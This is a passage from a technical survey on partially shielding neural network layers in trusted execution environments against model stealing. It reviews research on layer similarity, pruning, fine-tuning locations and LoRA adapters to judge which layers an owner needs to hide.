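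ViTs also complete the early stages of processing in a smaller share of their layers. The first half of 60 ResNet layers matched roughly the first quarter of a ViT's layers, and the second half matched about the next third. The last third of the ViT did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. An owner who applied a rule such as "the first half is generic" to both kinds of network would therefore hide quite different stages of processing in each.

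Even the first ViT layer does more than detect edges. Its attention step has several parallel parts, called heads. Some combine nearby patches, and others combine distant ones. The local heads produced features much like those of early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the heads covered longer distances.

The local heads also needed a lot of data to develop. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to focus on nearby patches in their early layers, and they performed much worse. An attacker could find it hard to relearn such layers from a few hundred queries. But the layers are still poor candidates for shielding if the attacker can take them from a public ViT trained on a similar scale, as they could for any victim model fine-tuned from that ViT.

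Transformers still show some order by depth. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) cites work by Mahaut and Baroni, who found that layers at similar depths tend to be the most alike across vision models, and that transformers change their features more smoothly than convolutional networks do. Models trained as classifiers discarded low-level image detail more strongly in their late layers, so the training task, as well as the architecture, seems to affect how much the late layers specialise.

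### What probes find in language models

An early study of language models, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), trained probes on BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences at once. The layers that mattered for parts of speech came first, followed by those for grammar, names, who did what to whom, and finally which words refer to the same thing. This is the order linguists would expect, and it held on average, though not for every sentence.

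However, that order runs from simple to complex, which is not the same as general to specific. Working out what "she" refers to is harder than spotting a noun, but it is useful for just as many tasks. So an owner can't conclude from this result that BERT's late layers are more private than its early ones.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) directly tested how useful the features from each layer are for other tasks. They used models including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, and 32 tasks such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

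Picking the best of several dozen layers after seeing the scores makes that layer look somewhat better than it is, but chance alone wouldn't keep putting the best layer near the middle. The drop in scores at the end fits the older view that layers run from general to specific, since Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised to the training objective. The rise before it is harder to interpret because, as with image networks, early features may just need more processing than a probe can do.

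The middle layers look like the most valuable part of the model to a thief who wants to use it for a new task, the kind of thief Li, Luo and colleagues worry about in *CoreGuard*. Hiding only the last layer would leave that thief with better features than the hidden ones, though this matters only if the middle layers are private.

### Leaving layers out

Gromov and colleagues tested how much a model needs its layers by removing them. For every block of *n* neighbouring layers, they measured the angle between the running sum before and after the block:

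$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left( \frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert x^{(\ell+n)} \rVert} \right)$$

They removed the block with the smallest angle, then repaired the damage with a little training on public web text. The models had between 2.7 and 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam barely changed at first, then collapsed to the level of guessing after the removal of about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The removable blocks were mostly late but excluded the last layer, which changed the sum a great deal. Removing layers backwards from the second-to-last worked about as well after the repair, but badly without it.

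The repair used a single GPU and a few hundred million tokens of ordinary text, without any answers from the original model. If an owner hid 30 of the removable late layers of Llama-2-70B, a thief could keep most of the model's exam performance without sending it a query, so limiting queries would not help.

Some abilities were much less robust. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. Huang and colleagues found the same difference between MMLU and GSM8K in SOLID's tests when they hid the last two layers of Llama2-70B.

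The late layers seem to do something for mathematics that the length of the answers alone doesn't explain. Small errors do add up in long answers. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time. But accuracy still held up when Gromov and colleagues made the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used a repair much closer to what a thief would do. They removed a quarter of the layers and trained the rest on the intact model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where it has to write the answer itself.

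They then gave mathematics every advantage by training all the remaining weights on the intact model's answers to GSM8K's training problems:

| Model | Intact accuracy on GSM8K | After removal and retraining | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 25% |

Before retraining, Qwen and Llama had scored 2.1% and 0.9%, so retraining on the answers restored a great deal of performance. A real thief might do better by filling the gap with new layers and training them along with the others, instead of running a shorter model. The table is best read as a minimum for what a thief with this many answers could recover.

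Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen and Llama and found no general rule linking a layer's position to the effect of removing it. Some early layers in Qwen and some late ones in Llama could be removed with little effect, while removing certain other layers made performance on mathematics or programming collapse. On 200 short sums with one-token answers, Llama's performance fell most when layers near the middle were removed. The ability to summarize news articles mostly remained.

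An owner who mainly wants to protect a model's mathematical ability might therefore do best to hide a middle block. But these single-layer tests involved no retraining, and a layer the model needs may still be easy to replace. Removing the first layer did so much damage that Shrestha and colleagues generally left it out of their comparison, yet anyone attacking a fine-tuned Llama can download the original Llama's first layer as a substitute.

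### What the second half of the network does

Csordás and colleagues studied what late layers add in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten GSM8K problems. Each layer's contribution, relative to the running sum it is added to, was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. If the growing sum were the only cause, the decline would be gradual, so the sharp drop must come from something the model learned.

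Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and hardly any on tokens after the next one. Yet the second-half layers mattered just as much for predicting the next token. The researchers conclude that these layers mainly refine the next token's probabilities.

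To check this, they applied the output layer to the running sum at each depth, as if the model ended there. The predictions began to converge on the final ones at about the depth where the contributions dropped. If the owner hides some late layers but leaves the output layer exposed, an attacker can use the same method to get a rough prediction from the sum just before the hidden layers.

These results also suggest a better explanation than the transition-layer theorem for why SOLID found early layers hard to relearn. An error in a replaced early layer affects most of the layers above it and the tokens after it, while an error in a late layer mostly affects one token. This explanation is still a guess, because the results come from skipping layers, which is cruder than replacing them with imperfect copies.

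The pattern doesn't seem limited to one model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of late layers in Qwen-2.5 models across sizes, training methods and tasks, although it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

### Similarity between independently trained language models

If the owner trained a model from scratch, the best public substitutes for its layers come from models trained by others. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 public models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, listed the ten texts with the closest activations to each text. To compare two layers, they counted how many of the ten texts appeared in both layers' lists.

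For one text about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Llama's layer 30 shared none with its own layer 10, but six with Gemma's layer 40. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were similar. A thief looking for a substitute layer would therefore start at about the same relative depth in the public model, then try the layers on either side, because the match is not exactly proportional.

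Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version, and these maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth.

But the agreement is coarse. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how far apart 16 models placed pairs of sentences in their second-to-last layer. The correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs, but about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. The models consistently placed a sentence about cooking far from one about football, but differed on which of two cooking sentences was closer to a third.

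*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) may reconcile this with Wolfram and Schein's finding that models share neighbours. It shows that wider and deeper networks automatically get higher similarity scores. After correction for this effect, much of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but agreement about the exact distances did not. A public layer could therefore have roughly the right features for a victim's exposed layers and still get the finer distinctions wrong.

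The architecture also accounts for part of the score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports high CKA between seven language models with no common ancestor. With random weights, the models still had an average CKA of 0.46. An owner who measures a CKA of 0.5 between a private layer and a public one therefore learns very little about whether a thief could use the public layer.

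Researchers have not settled which depths are most alike across models. Wolfram and Schein cite a 2020 comparison by Wu and others in which early layers were more alike than late ones. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B and found the middle layers most alike on some measures but not on others.

Wu and Khosla give a reason to expect different models to have similar first layers. When they scrambled the word order for one of two models, the correlation between the models' first layers stayed nearly as high as it was on intact sentences. In the second-to-last layer, it fell from 0.47 to 0.22. First layers apparently reflect which words are present more than how they are arranged, so a public first layer might replace a private one after a simple linear conversion. In SOLID's setting, the attacker can see the hidden layer's output and fit the conversion to it. Huang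 and colleagues instead trained a random layer on that output, so they did not test this attack.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps to join models of the same family, mostly at middle layers. The joined models recovered only part of the performance of the models that supplied their later layers.

### Borrowing an output layer

An image classifier's final layer scores categories chosen by its owner, but language models all score tokens, so one model's output layer might work for another. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) took the features that one model produces just before its output layer, converted them with a linear map, and fed them to another model's output layer. They fitted each map on 4,000 examples and did not train either model further.

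On 100 MMLU questions, the results for the two larger models were:

| Layers from | Accuracy with its own output layer | Output layer borrowed from | Accuracy with the borrowed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Llama3-8B | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Llama3.2-1B | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Gemma3-270M | 68% |
| Llama3-8B | 58% | Qwen2.5-7B | 48% |
| Llama3-8B | 58% | Llama3.2-1B | 58% |
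| Llama3-8B | 58% | Gemma3-270M | 49% |

With so few questions, differences of a few points are not meaningful. But Qwen kept nearly all of its accuracy with an output layer from a model with only 270 million weights. If an owner hid only the output layer, a thief could download a substitute from almost anywhere. The thief could fit the map without the victim's answers, just by running the same texts through the exposed layers and the public model.

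Multiple-choice questions are an easy test, since the borrowed layer only has to pick one of four letters. When 34 pairs of models wrote free text, the quality varied widely and correlated strongly (0.90) with how similarly the two models split text into tokens. Models with fewer than 4 billion weights did poorly as the source. Keeping the tokenizer private might therefore protect an output layer better than keeping its weights private.

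The method failed almost entirely at early and middle layers, and worked only at the last one or two. Gorbett and Jana take this to mean that models share the form of their output but not the reasoning that leads to it. Another possible explanation is that a single linear map can't replace all the remaining layers. Either way, hiding several late layers along with the output layer would stop this attack, but not one that trains replacements for the hidden layers.

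### What would settle the order

Transformer layers do not progress steadily from general to specific. Usefulness for other tasks peaks in the middle layers, and the layers that matter most vary with the model and the ability tested. The general-to-specific pattern fits best at the end of the network, where transformer layers are also specialised. However, they are mostly specialised for a task that public models share, so little of that specialisation is private to the owner. The argument from image classifiers still applies when a model has its own final layer for the owner's categories.

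None of these studies repeats the experiment that established the order in image networks, which trained networks on different tasks and compared them layer by layer. An experimenter could do this for language models by training several copies of a transformer from scratch on computer code and several on news, with the same tokenizer. Each layer could then be given a specificity score like that of Magill and colleagues, equal to the similarity between models trained on the same kind of text minus the similarity between models trained on different kinds. Subtracting removes much of the similarity that comes from the running sum, because the sum raises both figures. Stitching the models together at each layer would show whether the score predicts what a thief could reuse.

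One could train a second set of models on the same news to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. If the late layers differed between the two objectives but not between code and news, they would be specialised for the objective. An owner could not then count on the late layers to contain the private subject matter.

The order would count as stable if the layers ranked similarly across random starts, model families, kinds of text and similarity measures. The experiment would also need models of several sizes, because training even one large model from scratch is expensive and results from small models can be misleading, as those from OPT-350M may have been in SOLID's tests.

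## Where does fine-tuning change a transformer?

When a company fine-tunes a public transformer, the only private part is the difference between the new weights and the public ones. To choose what to shield, the company needs to know which layers hold that difference and which part of it a thief would need. In the language model BERT, fine-tuning mostly changed the late layers, as the advice from image networks would suggest. But the depth of the changes varied with the task, and in later experiments the first layer was the best one to train for some tasks.

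### Three measurements of change

An owner who still has the public weights can measure how much fine-tuning changed layer *i* in three ways. The simplest is how far the weights moved:

$$\text{weight change}_i = \lVert \theta_i^{\text{victim}} - \theta_i^{\text{public}} \rVert$$

The owner can also run the same inputs through both models and compare layer *i*'s output activations. Or the owner can restore the public weights in only layer *i* of the victim model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This reset loss is the substitution penalty at zero queries for a single layer, so it comes closest to what an attacker faces.

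The three measurements can give completely different results. Suppose the inputs are pairs (*a*, *b*), where each number is 1 or −1, and the owner wants the output "yes" whenever *b* is 1. Layer 1 computes a weighted sum of *a* and *b*. Layers 2 and 3 each multiply the result by one number, and the network outputs "yes" if the final number is positive.

| Layer | Public weights | Fine-tuned weights | Weight change | Output for (1, 1), public and fine-tuned | Accuracy after resetting this layer |
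|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 and 2.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.9 and 10.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 and 21 | 100% |

The weights changed most in layer 2 and the activations changed most after layer 3, but only layer 1 matters, because the other two layers just make the numbers bigger. In layer 1, *a* determines whether the sum is positive in the public version, and *b* does in the fine-tuned version.

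The activations after layer 3 moved so far because they include the changes made by every layer before it. Real transformers also carry early changes forward in their running sum, so their late activations could differ most from the public model's even if training had changed all the layers equally.

The reset loss can also understate a layer's importance, because when two layers have learned the same new skill and the owner resets only one, the other can compensate.

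### The late layers of BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and identifying the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing).

One study compared the activations of 5,000 tokens in the public model and the fine-tuned one. For each layer, it scored how similar each pair of tokens was in each model, then correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means no change. The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task. With MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. The SQuAD model stayed close to the public one up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

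Because changes accumulate from layer to layer, we can't tell from these scores alone which layers training changed. Merchant and colleagues therefore froze the first *k* layers at their public weights and fine-tuned only the rest. Accuracy on MNLI did not fall significantly until they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, performance fell when three or fewer layers could change, and on parsing it fell with even fewer layers frozen. For the first two tasks, then, public early layers worked about as well as fine-tuned ones, and the case for shielding late layers depends on this.

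However, a frozen network is an easier case for the public layers than an attack would be. In a frozen network, the late layers are trained from the start with the public early layers. If the owner fine-tunes everything, the late layers adapt to slightly altered early layers, and an attacker who puts the public ones back has to repair the mismatch. MNLI has about 433,000 sentence pairs, so under the usual limit of 1% of the dataset, the attacker would have about 4,300 queries to make the repair.

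Activations changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences, where the fine-tuned models still behaved much like the public one. An owner who compares a fine-tuned model with the public one on general web text could therefore miss much of the change.

In an earlier study, *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) counted how many late layers needed tuning. They froze the token embeddings and at least the first half of the layers, and tuned the rest on standard language tasks. To reach 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning, the 12-layer BERT needed only its last three layers tuned, and the 12-layer RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer, needed five. The 24-layer versions needed six and seven, respectively. These counts exclude CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, on which the 12-layer BERT's score fell from 58.3 to 47.5 when only three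 layers were tuned.

Ninety percent is a low bar on some of these tasks. With all 12 layers frozen and only the output layers trained, BERT judged whether film reviews were positive with 84.9% accuracy, which is already 92% of the 92.7% it reached with full fine-tuning. MNLI is a better test because the frozen model did badly on it:

| Layers of the 12-layer BERT tuned | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
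| None | 56.4% |
| Last three | 82.0% |
| All | 84.2% |

The last three layers, which hold roughly a fifth of the model's weights, therefore account for (82.0 − 56.4) / (84.2 − 56.4), or about 92%, of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. An owner who tuned and shielded only those layers would expose nothing private and would lose about two points of accuracy.

Neither study tried the reverse, tuning a few early layers and freezing the late ones. Changing the late layers was usually enough, but we don't know whether changing other layers would have worked as well. Merchant and colleagues also mention that the last layers may change more than the others simply because they receive the strongest training signal, which starts at the output and can weaken on its way back through the network.

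### Tasks for which the early layers matter most

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a large source dataset, then adapted it to a small target dataset. They compared tuning a single block of layers at different positions in the network, with the other layers frozen.

The best block to tune depended on how the new data differed from the old. When the new pictures were the same kind but blurred or noisy, tuning the first block worked best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, this beat tuning the whole network by almost 3% on average, and it helped even with one labelled picture per category. When the categories stayed the same but contained different things, such as other kinds of vegetable, tuning a middle block worked best.

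Fine-tuning the last layer worked best when only the labels had changed. In one test, Lee, Chen and colleagues renumbered the ten CIFAR-10 categories so that category 0 became 9, category 1 became 8, and so on. The network already had the features it needed and only had to connect them to the new labels.

Most of these networks were ResNets, but two tests used a vision transformer, CLIP ViT-B/16. One test used Camelyon17, a dataset of medical images from different hospitals, and the other used FMoW, a dataset of satellite images of buildings and land from different regions and years.

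| Part tuned on the target data | Accuracy on Camelyon17 | Accuracy on FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Patch embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

The patch embedding turns each square of the picture into a list of features. Tuning it alone worked best for the hospital images, where much of the difference was in the lighting, while tuning the last three blocks worked best for the satellite pictures, where the shape and spacing of the buildings changed. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some varied by several points, but the best layers to tune for the two datasets were clearly at opposite ends of the transformer.

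This is a problem for any rule that uses depth to locate the owner's private contribution. If a clinic's model mainly had to learn how the clinic's scanner renders tissue, the last blocks might hold little of what it learned from the clinic's data. However, Lee, Chen and colleagues measured which layers are most useful to change, and ordinary fine-tuning, which can update every layer, may concentrate its changes elsewhere.

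The experiment also suggests that an owner can choose in advance which layers will differ from the public model. Tuning only one well-chosen block and shielding it would leave only public weights exposed, and might improve accuracy on small datasets. To choose the block, the owner could compare the size of the training error's gradient in each layer, relative to the size of the layer's weights. Tuning the layers selected by this score worked better than tuning all of them, but no better than the best choice made by hand.

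The starting networks had already learned from the source dataset, so the exposed layers would be free of private data only if that dataset were public. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of tuning a single block shrank as the target dataset grew, so an owner with a large private dataset may do better by tuning the whole network.

An owner who shielded only the patch embedding would also need the TEE to mask its output. The patch embedding is a single linear layer, so a thief who saw the unmasked output could solve for its weights.

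### Small changes and sparse changes

In language models, fine-tuning can make a model much more useful while changing its weights very little. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows*, found that each column of a fine-tuned weight table points in nearly the same direction as the matching column in the public model. They used this to attack schemes that disguise exposed weights by shuffling or rescaling the columns. Suppose the public columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the disguised table contains (−0.1, 3.1) and (2.9, 0.2). The columns have been swapped and rescaled, but their directions still show that the first matches (0, 1) and the second matches (1, 0).

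In tests on models including BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer, the attack matched over 98% of the columns correctly. The thief's copy then reached 1.67 times the black-box result, compared with 1.70 times with no protection. Wang, Dong and colleagues list TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard among the schemes that leave directions visible, so it is doubtful that these systems work better than hiding a few layers when the victim model was built from a public one.

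A thief who copied the unprotected fine-tuned weights did 1.70 times as well as one who started from the public weights and learned from the same answers, even though the two sets of weights pointed in almost the same direction. So a small change in a layer's weights doesn't justify leaving it exposed.

Developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, to improve reasoning and to make models behave as people want. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training changed only a small subnetwork, even when it was free to update every weight. The finding contradicts a common assumption among developers that such large changes in behaviour need changes throughout the weights.

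The owner can safely expose the unchanged weights, but how much that helps depends on where the changed ones are. If training changed a tenth of the weights, the changed weights might fill one layer in ten, and the owner could shield those layers whole. If they are instead scattered through every layer, shielding only some layers would always leave some of them exposed.

An owner could still separate scattered changes from the public weights. If *D* is a table that is zero wherever the weight stayed the same, a layer computes

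$$W_{\text{victim}}\,x = W_{\text{public}}\,x + D\,x$$

and the TEE needs to hold only *D*. In a model with eight billion weights, though, a tenth is 800 million numbers, and the TEE would also have to store their positions. Sparse differences are easier to hide than dense ones, but they may still be too large for a small TEE.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA avoids having to search for the difference, because it keeps the private weights in the narrow tables *A* and *B* from the start. Most versions also scale the product of those tables, so the layer computes

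$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

where *r*, the rank, is the width of the narrow tables and α is a setting chosen by the developer. Take a rank of 1, with (1, 2) as the column *B* and (3, −1) as the row *A*. Their product has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), so the second row of the change is just a multiple of the first. This restriction is what saves space.

A fine-tuning recipe in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) illustrates current practice. It attaches rank-64 adapters to four attention and three feed-forward weight matrices in every layer, and freezes the model's original weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it gets 224 adapters with about 168 million weights in total, or roughly 2% of the model's size.

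The adapters sit at every depth, so the recipe doesn't favour either end of the model. Switching an adapter off restores the public table exactly, which makes the reset loss easy to measure. An owner could test all 224 adapters without keeping a second copy of the model.

Developers already treat the public base model and the adapters as separate. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) uses what it considers a realistic setting, a model hub where everyone shares one base model and developers release only their adapters. An owner can't keep adapters secret by adding them to the public weights before release, because a thief can subtract those weights.

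The low rank helps the thief, who has far fewer numbers to relearn, in this one way. A black-box attacker has the same advantage, so the low rank would tend to raise the black-box baseline rather than lower the protected share.

An adapter is linear, like the patch embedding, so the TEE has to mask the adapter's input or output too. None of this helps an owner whose base model is itself private, as Li, Luo and colleagues point out.

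### The cost of shielding every adapter

The adapters need little memory or arithmetic, but they can require many data transfers. If the GPU runs the public tables and the TEE runs the adapters, each of the 224 adapters needs an input sent to the TEE and an output sent back to the GPU. That is up to 448 transfers per token, as many as ShadowNet would need on a model of this size.

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) puts every LoRA adapter inside an SGX enclave, together with the main attention and feed-forward weights. On a LLaMA-2 model cut down to four layers, it generated 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 when everything ran in the enclave and 17.40 when everything ran on the GPU.

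They justify shielding components at every depth by arguing that language models spread sensitive information across their layers, whereas image networks arrange it more by depth. This may be right, but they don't measure it. Their security test doesn't settle the matter either, because the attacker only sent queries and read the answers, and a model gives the same answers wherever its layers run. The stolen copy's drop in quality must therefore come from the system's other defence, which slightly randomises the model's output.

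### Shielding only the adapters a thief needs

*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid most of this traffic. It ranks the adapters by how much each one matters to model stealing, shields the most sensitive ones, and leaves the rest on the GPU.

The ranking comes from a procedure called RL-based sensitivity measurement, which adds random Gaussian noise during fine-tuning and uses a light form of reinforcement learning to find which adapters most influence a theft. The noise is a plausible stand-in for a thief's imperfect replacement of an adapter. If the model still works well with a disturbed adapter, a rough copy will probably be good enough for the thief, and hiding the original does little for the owner.

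A second step removes parts of the adapters chosen for shielding, which shrinks both their weights and the vectors that must pass into and out of the TEE.

The thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy against AegisGuard, the same level as when the TEE shielded the whole model. AegisGuard answered two to three times faster than earlier partial-shielding methods and used a quarter of the TEE memory. Some of that saving comes from the compression, so an owner who only exposed the less sensitive adapters would gain less.

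If the 39% figure holds up, training an adapter on private data doesn't always make it worth stealing, as TensorShield's results also suggested. As with TensorShield, the risk is that a thief might have a better attack than the ones Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried. Shielding all the adapters avoids that risk but makes the model slower.

A ranking of this kind is also specific to one model and one task. The surgical fine-tuning results suggest that the sensitive adapters could be near the input for one customer's data and near the output for another's, so a developer who protects many fine-tuned versions of the same base model should probably measure each one.

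### When the training method is unknown

Someone who has to protect a model without knowing how it was trained, such as a firm that sells shielding software, can get clues by subtracting the public weights from the fine-tuned ones. If the difference in each weight matrix has a low rank, the developer probably used LoRA. Whole layers of zeros suggest that the developer froze those layers, and zeros scattered through every layer suggest reinforcement learning. But many models go through several kinds of training in turn, and the total difference then combines the effects of all of them.

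A thief can subtract the public model's weights from those of the exposed layers. If the difference is low-rank, the same is probably true of the hidden layers, and the thief can replace them with the public weights plus a small trainable adapter.

The pattern of weight changes doesn't show which changes matter. The best evidence that late layers matter most comes from models with at most 355 million weights, fine-tuned for narrow tasks such as classifying sentences. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out all kinds of requests, might change different layers. Training on long mathematical answers might too, since removing middle layers can badly damage a model's arithmetic.

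An experimenter could find out by training copies of one public model with several billion weights on the same mathematics problems in three ways: full fine-tuning on worked solutions, LoRA on the same solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. A second set of models, trained on general instructions, would show whether the subject matters as much as the method. The experimenter would record the weight change, activation change and reset loss for blocks of layers at the beginning, middle and end of every model. The experimenter would then hide one block, put public weights in its place, and run the real attack with a limited number of queries.

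If the same block protected best under every training method, an owner could choose which block to shield by its depth. If the best block varied with the training method but always had the largest reset loss, a quick reset test could replace the simulated attacks that TensorShield uses. The reset loss might also fail to predict how well an attack works, most likely because some layers do a lot of harm when reset but are still easy to relearn. Owners would then have to keep running trial attacks or shield the whole difference.
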